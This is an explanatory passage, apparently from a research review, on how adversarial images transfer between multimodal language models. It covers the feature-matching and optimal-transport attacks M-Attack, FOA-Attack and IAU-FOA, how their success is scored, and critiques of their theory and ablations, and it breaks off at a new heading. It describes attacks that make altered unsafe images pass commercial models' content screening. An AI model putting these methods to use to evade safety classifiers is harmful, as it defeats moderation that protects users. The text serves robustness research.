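# Feature alignment and the transfer of adversarial images between multimodal models

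## What does it mean for an adversarial image to transfer between multimodal models?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a model misreads it. When the input is an image, the change is usually hard for a person to notice. For example, a photograph of a dog still looks like a dog to a person, but the model describes a street market. An attacker who has a model's weights can compute such an image directly. The same image sometimes misleads other models too, including commercial ones whose weights the attacker never had. Researchers call this transfer, and most of their explanations for it involve features, the lists of numbers that a model converts an image into.

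Multimodal large language models (MLLMs) are language models that also take images, such as the current GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Transfer matters because people can use these models to screen content. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used open models to make adversarial versions of unsafe pictures, then asked GPT-5.5 to classify them. GPT-5.5 flagged 76.3% of the original pictures as unsafe, but only 9.1% of the altered ones.

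### The path of an image through the model

These experiments often use photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, where each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. The first component to process the photograph is the vision encoder, a network that cuts it into square patches and turns them into feature vectors. ViT-B/32, an encoder from the CLIP family, cuts the photograph into 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels. ViT-B/16, from the same family, cuts it into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

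The encoder then computes one vector, called a patch feature, for each patch. Most encoders also produce a global feature, which is one vector that summarises the whole picture. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) therefore write the output of an encoder as a stack of N + 1 vectors, where N is the number of patches.

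The projector then converts the encoder's features into inputs for the language model. In LLaVA, an open MLLM that many of these studies use, the projector is a small neural network. BLIP-2, another open model, has a more elaborate projector that uses learned queries to extract visual information. The language model processes the converted features together with the user's prompt and writes an answer.

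In this design the language model never receives the pixels. If the features of the dog photograph resemble those of a street market, the language model has little other information about the image, so attackers target the encoder. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) provides fairly direct evidence that this is the right target. The study placed different attack-resistant vision encoders inside LLaVA and kept the language model the same. Adversarial images transferred well among the CLIP-based encoders and between two encoders from another family, AdvXL. They transferred poorly from one family to another, and sharing a language model did not significantly help.

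### Surrogates, victims and the pixel limit

The attacker computes the image on an open model, called the surrogate model, and then tries it on the victim model, usually without access to the victim's weights. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used these terms for an attack now known as AttackVLM and distinguished two goals. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the answer matches content the attacker chose beforehand.

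Targeted transfer is much harder. *Chain of Attack* (2024) reports that large models gave unrelated answers far more readily than the particular answer the attacker wanted. Targeted transfer is also more informative about features. A model can be confused in many ways, so two models may fail for different reasons. But if both describe a picture of a dog as a street market, the same small change to the pixels must have pushed both towards the same content.

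Some attackers query the victim model while they build the image. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) distinguishes "pure transfer", in which the attacker sends the victim nothing before the final test, from query-assisted transfer, in which the attacker uses the victim's answers to help decide where in the image to concentrate the changes. The paper's method succeeded in up to 93% of attempts in the first setting and up to 97% in the second. Only the first is transfer in the strict sense, because the attack uses no information from the victim.

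The limit on the change is usually 16/255 per colour value. A pixel with red 200, green 120 and blue 40 may end up anywhere between 184, 104, 24 and 216, 136, 56, so an orange pixel stays orange but becomes a little lighter, darker or differently tinted. Each change is small, but the attacker may change every value in the picture, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them.

### The feature-matching objective

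An attacker who cannot look inside the victim needs a substitute goal. The standard one is to pick a target image that shows the desired content and to move the adversarial image's features towards those of the target inside one or more surrogates. This is feature matching. Written out, with x for the original image, δ for the change and x_tar for the target image, the problem is:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{m=1}^{M} D_m\big(f_m(x+\delta),\ f_m(x_{\text{tar}})\big)\quad \text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

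Here f_m(·) is the features that surrogate m gives to an image, and D_m is a distance between two sets of features. The sum runs over all M surrogates. The condition on the right is the pixel limit, which allows no single colour value to change by more than ε, for example 16/255. In the simplest case, D_m is one minus the cosine similarity of the two global features. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

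The attacker solves this in small steps, typically a few hundred. At each step, the attacker works out which way to change each colour value to reduce the distance, moves the values slightly that way, and trims any change that exceeds the limit. The formula doesn't include the victim, so the attacker has to hope that a small distance inside the surrogates will also be small inside the victim.

AttackVLM used this objective with one surrogate at a time. Zhao and colleagues generated an image from a target sentence, then matched the adversarial image to the generated image. They also tried matching the adversarial image directly to the sentence, but the resulting images transferred less well.

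*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced M-Attack. At every step, the attack takes a random crop covering between half and all of the adversarial image, enlarges it to full size, and matches it to the target image or a crop of the target. Different regions of the adversarial image therefore have to carry target content more or less on their own. M-Attack also sums its matching objective over three CLIP encoders with different patch sizes and training data, and its success fell by about 40% when Li and colleagues removed this ensemble. On a hundred images, they reported success rates of 95% against GPT-4o and 29% against Claude 3.5.

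### Three things called alignment

The word "alignment" runs all through this literature, and it refers to at least three different things. (None of them is alignment in the sense of AI safety, the agreement of a model's behaviour with what people intend.)

"Alignment" can mean three things in this context. The first is feature matching, in which an attacker adjusts one image so that its features in a surrogate model match those of the target. The second is cross-model similarity, the degree to which two models give similar features to the same inputs. It is a property of the pair of models and doesn't depend on any attack. Researchers often measure it with centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two models arrange the same set of inputs. The third is image-text alignment, in which a single model with an image side and a text side places an image and its description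 near each other in one feature space. CLIP's developers trained it to do this.

The three readings are easy to confuse because a sentence such as "better alignment improves transfer" is plausible on all of them, but they differ in practice. In AttackVLM, matching an image directly to the target sentence exploits the surrogate's image-text alignment. With ViT-B/32 as the surrogate, the similarity between the adversarial image and the sentence reached 0.570, well above the 0.313 for an image generated from that sentence. Yet on the open model MiniGPT-4, these images raised the similarity between the answers and the target sentence only from 0.417 to 0.443, while image-to-image matching raised it to 0.522. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the images overfit to the surrogate, exploiting quirks that other models lack.

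### A near-perfect match that fails

Even image-to-image matching can succeed almost completely on the surrogate and have almost no effect on the victim. In the same AttackVLM experiments, with ViT-B/32 as the surrogate, the unaltered photographs had a similarity of 0.142 to the target sentences. The attack raised this to 0.302, nearly matching the 0.313 for images made from those sentences.

Adversarial images from this method barely moved LLaVA's answers toward the target sentences. The similarity between the two was 0.388 for the clean photographs and 0.400 for the adversarial ones. (These figures compare text with text and the earlier ones compare images with text, so only changes within each scale are meaningful.) On another open model, UniDiffuser, the same method raised the similarity from 0.402 to 0.700. So an attacker cannot predict which victim models an image will fool from the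 quality of its match in the surrogate alone.

The match was only nearly perfect, but a result from M-Attack makes it unlikely that the last hundredth of similarity mattered. Li and colleagues compared versions of their attack with and without cropping. Matching the whole image to the whole target produced the highest overall similarity in the surrogate models and the lowest success rate on the victim models.

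The early failure was specific to its combination of surrogate, pixel limit and victim, and adversarial images can transfer to LLaVA in other settings. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced FOA-Attack, reports results for AttackVLM on the later LLaVA-1.5 with twice the original pixel limit. AttackVLM succeeded on 11.3% of images with ViT-B/32 as surrogate and on 46.3% with a larger CLIP model.

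### How researchers score success

An MLLM answers in free text, so its answer can't be checked against a label. Since M-Attack, the usual procedure has been to ask the victim model to describe both the adversarial image and the target image. A language model then rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and the attempt counts as a success if the rating exceeds a threshold. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that succeed.

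M-Attack set the threshold at 0.3 and FOA-Attack at 0.5. Under the instructions that both gave the judge, ratings from 0.3 to 0.5 mean "same general theme but different descriptions", and the same subject appears only from 0.5 upwards. The FOA-Attack paper scored the same attacks at several thresholds, on a thousand images, and the effect is large:

| Attack and victim | ASR above 0.3 | above 0.5 | above 0.7 | above 0.9 |
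|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack on GPT-4o | 86.8% | 60.3% | 38.8% | 4.7% |
| FOA-Attack on GPT-4o | 94.8% | 75.1% | 57.9% | 11.2% |
| FOA-Attack on Claude 3.5 | 28.4% | 11.9% | 6.3% | 0.7% |

The ratings are also coarser than the scale suggests. In Li and colleagues' run on a thousand images, M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o was 86.8% at a threshold of 0.3, and 61.4% at both 0.4 and 0.5. About a quarter of all the images must therefore have received a rating just above 0.3, for descriptions that shared little more than a theme with the target. Whether these images count as successes depends on the threshold a paper uses. A description can also receive a high rating while still mentioning the original subject. The instructions tell the judge to be lenient when one description merely contains extra information, so an answer that mentions both the market and the dog could pass.

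Other studies do not use a judge. AttackVLM and *Chain of Attack* report the similarity between the answer and the target text, measured with CLIP's text encoders. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) counts a success in captioning when the CLIP similarity between image and text falls below a reference value. This criterion detects movement away from the right answer but not movement towards a chosen one.

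The pixel limit also differs between papers. AttackVLM uses 8/255, while most later work uses 16/255. By its own criterion, M-Attack succeeded on GPT-4o 82% of the time at 8/255 and 95% at 16/255. The commercial models being attacked also change. Nie and colleagues reran the two 2025 attacks on ten commercial models from 2026, with a pixel limit of 16/255 and a threshold of 0.5. M-Attack averaged 36.2% and FOA-Attack 44.0%, while their own newer attack reached 77.1% with the same surrogates.

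Reported success rates can differ widely even under the same stated conditions. The M-Attack paper reports a 2% success rate for AttackVLM on GPT-4o with a large CLIP surrogate, at 16/255 and a threshold of 0.3. The FOA-Attack paper reports 69.9% for what looks like the same attack under the same conditions. One team used a hundred images and the other a thousand, but sampling can hardly explain so large a gap, so the implementations presumably differed. Comparing the 2% from one paper with a new method's result from the other could therefore greatly exaggerate the new method's improvement. Success rates are most informative when compared within a single experiment, where every attack is tested on the same images and victim models and scored by the same judge.

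### Two claims to test

The first claim is that richer feature matching improves transfer. In the FOA-Attack paper, Jia and colleagues argue that attacks which match only the global feature ignore the detail in the patch features and so overfit the surrogate. FOA-Attack also matches groups of patch features, using optimal transport, which moves one distribution onto another with the least total movement. The improvement over M-Attack on GPT-4o, from 60.3% to 75.1%, deserves to be taken seriously because both figures come from the same experiment. But the two attacks differ in more than one way, and the overall gain does not show which difference produced it. The failure of whole-image matching also shows that a smaller feature distance is not always better. If richer matching helps, it must help by selecting features that other models share.

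The second claim is that similarity between models explains transfer. Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2023 that transfer attacks depend heavily on the similarity between victim and surrogate. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026), a study of attacks on the stored memories of AI agents, gives a similar reason for using CLIP surrogates, stating that transfer attacks tend to fool independently trained models with similar features. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy attribute failed transfer to differences between models, arguing that different encoders concentrate on different regions of the same image.

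The LLaVA experiment with interchangeable encoders fits this claim, but it fits others equally well. Encoders of one family tend to have similar features, but they may also share an architecture and a training method, and any of these might explain why the attack transfers. If the attack's success is also the only evidence that two models are similar, then explaining that success by their similarity is circular. A proper test has to measure the models' similarity on ordinary images first, and then check whether it predicts which pairs of models an attack will transfer between. A test of the first claim should instead keep the models, pixel limit and cropping fixed, and change only how the attack matches features.

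## How do attacks based on optimal transport match the features of two images?

Global feature matching compares a single vector from each image. Patch features are harder to match because ViT-B/16 produces 196 of them per image, and there is no preset rule for which patch of the dog photograph should come to resemble which patch of the street market. An attack that uses patch features therefore has to pair them before it can reduce the distances between them. Optimal transport chooses all the pairs together to minimize the total mismatch.

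### Masses, costs and plans

Optimal transport starts with two sets of points. Every point has a mass, and the masses in each set add up to 1. A cost matrix C gives the cost C_ij of moving one unit of mass from point i in the first set to point j in the second. A plan P is a table of the same shape, and its entry P_ij is the amount of mass that goes from i to j. One point may split its mass between several partners, an idea that Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, credits to the mathematician and economist Leonid Kantorovich. With a_i and b_j for the masses of the points, the problem is:

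$$\min_{P\ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}P_{ij}\quad \text{subject to}\quad \sum_j P_{ij}=a_i,\quad \sum_i P_{ij}=b_j$$

The two conditions fix the row and column sums of the plan. The mass leaving point i in the first set must equal a_i, and the mass arriving at point j in the second must equal b_j.

Suppose that an adversarial image and a target image have only two features each, that every feature has mass 1/2, and that the cost of a pair is one minus its cosine similarity:

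| Cost | Target feature 1 | Target feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial feature 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial feature 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The row and column sums leave only one free number. If s is the mass that goes from adversarial feature 1 to target feature 1, the same amount must go from adversarial feature 2 to target feature 2, and 0.5 − s must go to each of the other two pairs. The total cost is then 0.75 − 1.1s, which is lowest when s takes its largest possible value, 0.5. This plan costs 0.20, while uniform matching, which puts 0.25 on each of the four pairs, costs 0.475.

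An attack changes the pixels to raise the similarity of each pair, weighted by the pair's mass in the plan. With the best plan, all the weight falls on the two pairs that already match fairly well. Uniform matching spends half of the weight on pulling adversarial feature 1 towards target feature 2 and adversarial feature 2 towards target feature 1. If every vector has length 1, the average similarity over all pairs equals the inner product of the two sets' averages. Uniform matching therefore compares one averaged vector with another, which gives little more information than comparing global features. A plan that concentrates its weight on particular pairs can use differences between patches that are lost in the average.

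### Entropic smoothing and Sinkhorn iteration

Exact solvers for optimal transport are slow. *Sinkhorn Distances* (Cuturi, 2013) reports that their running time grows at least as fast as d³ log d for d points on each side, and that one comparison with a few hundred points could take more than a few seconds. An attack has to solve a new transport problem for every surrogate at every step, so an attack with three surrogates and 300 steps solves 900 problems to make one adversarial image.

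Cuturi's remedy was to reward plans for spreading their mass. The measure of spread is entropy, which is highest when the mass is as even as the row and column sums allow. The smoothed problem keeps the same sums and minimises

$$\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}P_{ij} + \lambda\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\log P_{ij}$$

where λ is the strength of the smoothing. The solution always has the form

$$P_{ij} = u_i\, e^{-C_{ij}/\lambda}\, v_j$$

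with one positive number u_i for each row and one v_j for each column. Sinkhorn iteration finds these numbers by alternation. It rescales every row to its correct sum, then every column, which slightly spoils the rows, and repeats until both are right. Each round only needs multiplications of a matrix with a vector, which graphics processors do very quickly.

With λ = 0.1, the four exponential terms in the example are about 0.368, 0.0003, 0.0009 and 0.050. One round of row and column scaling already gives a plan with 0.491 and 0.4995 on the diagonal and a total cost of 0.206. The rows then sum to 0.492 and 0.508, and it takes roughly a hundred more rounds to bring them within 0.001 of 0.5. The plan settles at about 0.498 on each diagonal entry and costs about 0.202. Stronger smoothing moves it towards uniform matching:

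| Smoothing λ | Mass on each good pair | Mass on each bad pair | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.200 |
| 0.1 | 0.498 | 0.002 | 0.202 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.337 |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.183 | 0.401 |
| very large | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.475 |

Peyré proves that the results at both ends of this table hold in general. As the smoothing approaches zero, the plan approaches an optimal one, and as the smoothing grows, the plan approaches one that does not depend on the costs.

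Whether 0.1 counts as light smoothing depends on how much the costs differ. In the example, the good partner has a lower cost by 0.7 for one adversarial feature and by 0.4 for the other. If the difference were only 0.05 for both, the same smoothing would put a weight of just 0.311 on each good pair, and the attack would again be close to averaging.

### A point without a good counterpart

Now suppose that adversarial feature 2 comes from a patch of plain grass that resembles nothing in the street market, so that its costs are both 0.9 instead of 0.7 and 0.3. The best plan still pairs it with target feature 2, because the plan must send out all of its half of the mass and target feature 2 must receive half. The total cost is now 0.50, and this pair accounts for 0.45 of it.

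Smoothing can't help, because it changes how a row divides its mass but not the row's sum. Half of the attack's local weight therefore goes into making grass look like, say, a shop sign. Some direction in pixel space will raise this similarity on the surrogate, but if the two patches have nothing in common, that direction may well be specific to the surrogate.

### OT-Attack: pictures and captions

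*OT-Attack* (Han, Jia and colleagues, 2023), the earliest of the three attacks discussed here, was aimed at image-text retrieval, the task of finding the right caption for a picture or the right picture for a caption. It was an untargeted attack, meant to break the match between a picture and its captions, not to match two images. It altered the picture within a tight pixel limit of 2/255 and also made small changes to the captions.

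OT-Attack's first set of points contains copies of the picture, which Han and colleagues rescaled to six sizes between half and double the original and flipped horizontally, and the second set contains the captions. An earlier method, Set-level Guidance Attack (SGA), averaged the similarity over every pair of copy and caption, which is uniform matching. Han and colleagues argued that zooming in on part of a picture can make it fit one caption well and the others badly, so an average dilutes the good match. They had also found that SGA transferred better with a few copies than with one, but that transfer declined when it used many, which they attributed to overfitting.

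OT-Attack replaces the average with a transport plan computed by the Sinkhorn algorithm. The cost of pairing a copy of the image with a caption is one minus their similarity, and the plan gives the most weight to the pairs that fit best. The attack changes the pixels to raise the total cost, which focuses it on the strongest links between the image and its captions. Each caption's total weight is fixed, so one easily matched caption can't absorb all of it.

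Optimal transport is supposed to improve transfer because a plain average keeps reinforcing whatever the surrogate already emphasises and leaves other regions nearly unchanged, so the attack has little effect on a victim model that relies on those regions. This is plausible, but rescaling and flipping alone would leave the whole scene in every copy, so the copies may differ in content less than the zooming example suggests.

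The papers use the smoothing parameter λ differently. A larger λ means less smoothing in Cuturi's notation but more in FOA-Attack. Han and colleagues describe their λ in Cuturi's way but divide the cost by it in the computation, so a larger λ produces more smoothing.

### FOA-Attack: global features and clustered patches

FOA-Attack, which Jia and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, applies optimal transport to targeted attacks. Like M-Attack, it takes random crops and uses three CLIP encoders as surrogates.

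At each step, and for each surrogate, Jia and colleagues compute two losses. The global loss is one minus the cosine similarity of the two global features. For the local loss, the attack first groups the patch features of each image with K-means, a standard clustering method that places n centres so that every patch feature lies close to one of them. The centre is the average of its group. The attack then computes the cost of every pair of centres, finds a Sinkhorn plan π with λ = 0.1, and takes the total transport cost as the local loss:

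$$L = \big(1-\cos(X, Y)\big) + 0.2\sum_{a,b} C_{ab}\,\pi_{ab}$$

Here X and Y are the global features of the adversarial image and the target, and a and b run over their cluster centres. The optimal transport term is an addition to M-Attack's objective with a weight of only 0.2, so the global feature still dominates.

FOA-Attack starts with three centres per image and tries again with five if the attack fails. The description of the method does not specify which model is used to judge failure. If it is the victim model, the attack uses the victim's output to select which images get a second attempt, so it would no longer be a transfer attack in the strict sense.

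The paper's equations are also inconsistent about the masses. The stated constraints require every row and column of π to sum to 1, which gives the plan a total mass of n, but the Sinkhorn updates use masses of 1/n, which give a total of 1. With or without smoothing, the two resulting plans differ only by a factor of n. In the two-feature example, the stated constraints would double the lowest cost from 0.20 to 0.40.

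The factor does matter once the attack adds the local loss to the global one. With the masses in the updates, the local loss is an average transport cost per unit of mass, so a weight of 0.2 has the same effect with three centres as with five. With the stated constraints, the same weight would act like 0.6 with three centres and 1.0 with five. Someone who reimplements FOA-Attack from the constraints would therefore give the patches three to five times as much influence as someone who follows the updates.

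The last component is the weighting of the surrogates. At every step, FOA-Attack divides each surrogate's current loss by its previous loss. A low ratio means that the loss is falling fast, and the attack gives that surrogate a lower weight. Jia and colleagues' reasoning is that an encoder which is easy to satisfy would otherwise dominate, and the image would end up fitting that encoder alone. With t surrogates and ratios S_i, the weight is:

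$$W_i = t\,\frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

The rule changes the weights only slightly. If the three ratios are 0.90, 0.98 and 1.00, the weights are 0.94, 1.02 and 1.04, so even a surrogate whose loss drops by a tenth in a single step loses only about 6% of its normal weight. The attack also draws new random crops at every step, so part of any change in the ratio comes from the crops.

### What clustering discards

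Clustering reduces the matching problem from 196 × 196 pairs to 3 × 3 or 5 × 5. Jia and colleagues justify it by arguing that dozens of patches of sky, for example, give nearly the same vector, so matching each one separately adds mostly noise. But the cluster centres leave out information that might matter.

The clearest loss from clustering is information about cluster size, because every centre gets the same mass however many patches it represents. Suppose the target has 150 patches of sky, 40 of buildings and 6 of people, and K-means separates them cleanly. Each group gets a third of the mass, so one patch of people counts 25 times as much as one patch of sky. In the adversarial image too, a small group of patches gets as much total weight as a large one.

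This could be an advantage, because the content of a caption often depends on small objects rather than large backgrounds. It also means that FOA-Attack does not literally match the distribution of patch features. A market scene with a little sky and one that is mostly sky can have the same three centres, and the local loss would then not distinguish between them.

The centres also hide the variation within each group, so the attack cannot distinguish 40 nearly identical patches from a varied group with the same average. With only three centres, K-means may merge a small object into its surroundings, leaving the object with almost no effect on the matching. The cost depends only on the feature vectors, so a cluster in the lower left of the dog photograph can pair with one in the upper right of the market. Encoders do put some information about position into patch features, but the transport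 problem does not require the attack to preserve the layout.

Finally, the groups can change as the image changes. A patch near the border between two clusters may switch clusters between steps, which slightly changes the terms of the local loss. The attack treats the groups as fixed while it computes each update, so it does not account for how the update affects the grouping.

### IAU-FOA: relaxed masses

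In 2026, Jia and colleagues published an extended version called IAU-FOA. It keeps the global loss and the clustered patches but raises the weight of the local loss from 0.2 to 2.0, so the patches count for more than the global feature. The number of centres is ten throughout. The surrogates are now three CLIP encoders, the small open MLLM InternVL3-1B, and DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text.

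The attack also changes the inputs and the weighting of surrogates. At each step it makes five copies of the adversarial image, multiplying the brightness by factors from 0.25 to 4 and randomly varying the strength of each colour channel by up to half. It averages the gradients over the copies, so the adversarial change has to work under different exposures and tints. With five copies, five surrogates and 300 steps, one image requires solving 7,500 transport problems.

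IAU-FOA reverses FOA-Attack's stated rule for weighting surrogate encoders. It tracks each encoder's similarity score, where FOA-Attack tracks a loss, and gives more weight to encoders whose score has risen most. FOA-Attack's rule would reduce the weight of an encoder that is quickly coming to match the target. Both papers report that their own rule beats equal weights, which makes FOA-Attack's explanation for its rule hard to accept.

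The main change to the transport itself addresses the problem of the grass and the shop sign. Jia and colleagues argue that fixed masses force matches between some clusters that don't really correspond, and that these matches steer the image towards incidental similarities in the surrogate. They therefore let the row and column sums deviate from their prescribed values, with a penalty for doing so. This is an existing technique called unbalanced optimal transport. *Scaling Algorithms for Unbalanced Optimal Transport Problems* (Chizat, Peyré and colleagues, 2016) showed how to extend Sinkhorn iteration to it while still only rescaling rows and columns.

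In IAU-FOA the extension amounts to an exponent. Ordinary Sinkhorn iteration multiplies a row by whatever factor restores its sum. The relaxed version damps the correction by raising the scaling to a power between 0 and 1:

$$u_i = \left(\frac{a_i}{\sum_j e^{-C_{ij}/\lambda}\,v_j}\right)^{\rho_i/(\rho_i+\lambda)}$$

The number ρ_i sets how strongly the attack penalizes a deviation. A large ρ_i brings the exponent close to 1 and keeps the mass nearly fixed, while a ρ_i of zero removes the constraint. For the target's clusters, ρ is always 0.2, which gives an exponent of 2/3. For the adversarial image's clusters, it depends on confidence. The attack takes each cluster's highest similarity to any target cluster, divides it by the average of these values over all clusters, and multiplies the result by 0.2. Clusters with a strong match therefore keep most of their mass, while clusters without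 one can lose most of theirs.

The example with the grass patch shows how strong the effect is. The best similarities of the two adversarial features are 0.9 and 0.1, and their average is 0.5, so the relative confidences are 1.8 and 0.2. The exponents become 0.78 and 0.29. With λ = 0.1, the three ways of treating the masses give these results:

| Treatment of masses | Mass leaving the grass feature | Its share of the whole plan |
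|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.500 | 50% |
| Relaxed equally for all features | 0.094 | 16% |
| Relaxed according to confidence | 0.030 | 6% |

The attack then divides the plan by its total mass, so the weights again add up to about 1, and treats the plan as constant when computing the gradient. The relaxation therefore affects the image only by changing the weight of each pair of clusters.

One objection to this design is that, in a targeted attack, a low similarity may simply mean that the attack has not yet changed that part of the image. Early on, few patches of a dog photograph will resemble a street market, and the confidence rule gives the least weight to those that resemble it least, even though they need to change the most. The rule also reduces the weight on part of the target. In the example, target feature 2 receives half of the weight with fixed masses but only about 11% with the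 confidence rule, because the feature that would have matched it has dropped out.

The algorithm doesn't distinguish a cluster that can't match from one that doesn't match yet. The rule may still be a good compromise, since the global loss continues to pull the whole image towards the target and the attack recalculates the confidences at every step. The ablations, in which researchers remove one component at a time, can test whether relaxation improves transfer.

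### Theorem 1 and its first assumption

Theorem 1 in the IAU-FOA paper also gives a reason why transport should help on a victim model. It compares the smoothed transport plan with fixed masses to uniform matching, as two ways of weighting the same K adversarial and K target clusters. Under two assumptions, a single small gradient step with the transport plan improves the victim's match to the target more than the same step with uniform matching does.

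The theorem's comparison is narrower than the paper's title might suggest. It covers balanced transport, the version that IAU-FOA replaces, but not confidence-based relaxation. It shows that balanced transport beats uniform matching of clusters, whereas M-Attack, the baseline that FOA-Attack was designed to improve on, matches only global features. The theorem therefore doesn't show that adding patch features is better than leaving them out.

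The first assumption concerns the surrogate. It states that the clusters have a correct one-to-one pairing, and that for every adversarial cluster each wrong partner costs at least Δ more than the right one. From this, Jia and colleagues derive a limit on the mass q that the transport plan puts on wrong pairs:

$$q \le \frac{\lambda \log K}{\Delta}$$

Each unit of mass on a wrong pair adds at least Δ to the cost, so a plan with mass q on wrong pairs costs at least qΔ more than the fully correct plan. In the smoothed problem, a gain in the entropy term must offset this extra cost, and that gain is at most λ log K. So q is at most λ log K / Δ, whereas uniform matching always puts 1 − 1/K of its mass on wrong pairs.

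In the original two-feature example, Δ is 0.4 and the bound is 0.17. The actual mass on wrong pairs is 0.004, against 0.5 for uniform matching, so the bound is loose but still low enough to show that optimal transport does better than uniform matching. With IAU-FOA's own settings of ten clusters and λ = 0.1, the bound is 0.23/Δ and uniform matching puts 0.9 of the mass on wrong pairs. Even in the best case, the bound is below 0.9 only if Δ is above 0.256. Every adversarial cluster's cosine similarity to its right partner would then have to be at least 0.256 higher than its similarity to any other target cluster. Anyone with the surrogate's weights could measure whether this happens in practice.

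It is also unclear which pairing would be correct. If the source image shows a dog and the target shows a street market, nothing among the stalls naturally corresponds to the dog's ear. The theorem assumes that every cluster has exactly one correct partner, but Jia and colleagues relaxed the masses because they think some clusters have no reliable partner. The theorem therefore applies to the case where their main improvement would be least necessary.

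### The assumption about the victim

The second assumption connects the surrogate to the victim, and most of the explanatory weight rests on it. Let g_v be the direction in pixel space that most quickly improves the victim's match to the target, and let g_ij be the direction that most quickly raises the similarity of adversarial cluster i and target cluster j in the surrogate. The assumption is:

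$$\langle g_v, g_{ij}\rangle = \begin{cases} A + e_{ij} & \text{if the pair is correct}\\ -B + e_{ij} & \text{if the pair is wrong}\end{cases}$$

A is positive, B is zero or positive, and the errors e_ij are never larger than some number ξ. If we ignore the errors, a change that improves a correct pair in the surrogate also improves the match in the victim, and a change that improves a wrong pair either worsens that match or doesn't affect it.

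The rest follows quickly. The benefit to the victim from any plan is A − (A + B)q, apart from the errors, so a plan with less wrong mass does better. The advantage of transport over uniform matching is at least

$$(A+B)\left(1-\frac{1}{K}-\frac{\lambda\log K}{\Delta}\right) - 2\xi$$

When this is positive, a standard smoothness argument extends it from directions to actual steps, if the step is small enough and the victim's gradient doesn't change too abruptly.

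To explain transfer, we need to know why a pixel change computed on one encoder has the intended effect on another. The second assumption is that it does, for correct pairs, so most of what needs explaining is assumed. The theorem shows that, under this assumption, a matching rule that finds correct pairs benefits more than one that doesn't. This is a legitimate result about matching, but it doesn't identify any property of the two encoders that would make A large for one victim and close to zero for another.

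Jia and colleagues write that the theorem doesn't prove that the full attack improves unconditionally, or establish whether the assumptions hold for any particular closed victim. They also point out that the theorem concerns an ordinary gradient step, while the attack uses only the sign of each component and moves every colour value by the same amount. Taking signs can change which plan does better, and a smaller step size doesn't necessarily prevent this. The theorem also doesn't cover the complete attack, which takes hundreds of steps with changing clusters and weights.

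Jia and colleagues show that the conditions can hold by constructing a small example with two clusters and a single adjustable number t in place of the pixels. Correct pairs in the surrogate become more similar as t increases, wrong pairs become less similar twice as fast, and the victim's match to the target is defined as t itself. From t = 0, a step with the transport plan moves t to 0.01, while a step with uniform matching moves it to −0.01. The example proves that the assumptions are consistent, which is all they claim for it. The surrogate and victim agree because the example was built that way. Real encoders are not guaranteed to agree, but if the victim is an open model, a researcher can check by computing both gradients.

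## Is optimal-transport matching the reason these attacks transfer better?

FOA-Attack and IAU-FOA both succeed more often than M-Attack, but each differs from it in several ways. A fair test of optimal transport would replace only that component with a simpler way of pairing patches. The published experiments come close to this, but none makes exactly that replacement.

### FOA-Attack's original results

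For their 2025 paper, Jia and colleagues paired 1,000 photographs from a competition on adversarial attacks with 1,000 target images from MSCOCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. They used three CLIP encoders as surrogates and counted an attack as successful only if its rating was above 0.5.

| Victim | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 75.1% | 14.8 |
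| GPT-4.1 | 60.8% | 77.3% | 16.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 44.8% | 53.4% | 8.6 |
| Claude 3.7 | 8.9% | 15.8% | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (open) | 52.6% | 70.7% | 18.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B (open) | 21.3% | 35.3% | 14.0 |

Newer models have replaced all the commercial ones in this table, so the rates are out of date. The differences are too large to be chance, since the 95% margin of error on each is under 5 points. They also don't depend on the judge's overall rating. In a smaller test with 100 images, Jia and colleagues checked GPT-4o's answers against three keywords that people had chosen for each target. At least two keywords matched in 76% of cases for FOA-Attack and 54% for M-Attack.

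To see which part of the attack was responsible, they removed one component at a time, again on 100 images:

| Version | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full FOA-Attack | 81% | 16% |
| Equal weights for the surrogates | 79% | 13% |
| Without global matching | 78% | 14% |
| Without patch matching | 76% | 12% |
| M-Attack | 73% | 10% |

Removing patch matching lowers the success rate more than removing any other component, from 81% to 76%, but with only 100 images this drop could be due to chance. The margin of error on the 81% is about 8 points either way. Testing every version on the same images makes the comparison more precise, but not enough to change this conclusion. In the case most favourable to matching, the full attack succeeded on all 76 images that the reduced version did, plus five more. If the two versions were equally good, all five disagreements would still favour the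 same version about one time in sixteen, which misses the usual standard of one in twenty. Any other pattern of disagreements would be weaker evidence.

The 8-point lead over M-Attack is also uncertain, because its statistical significance depends on how much the two attacks' successes overlap. If FOA-Attack alone succeeded on eight images and M-Attack alone on none, chance would be an unlikely explanation. If those counts were 14 and six, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 12% of the time.

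### The second attempt

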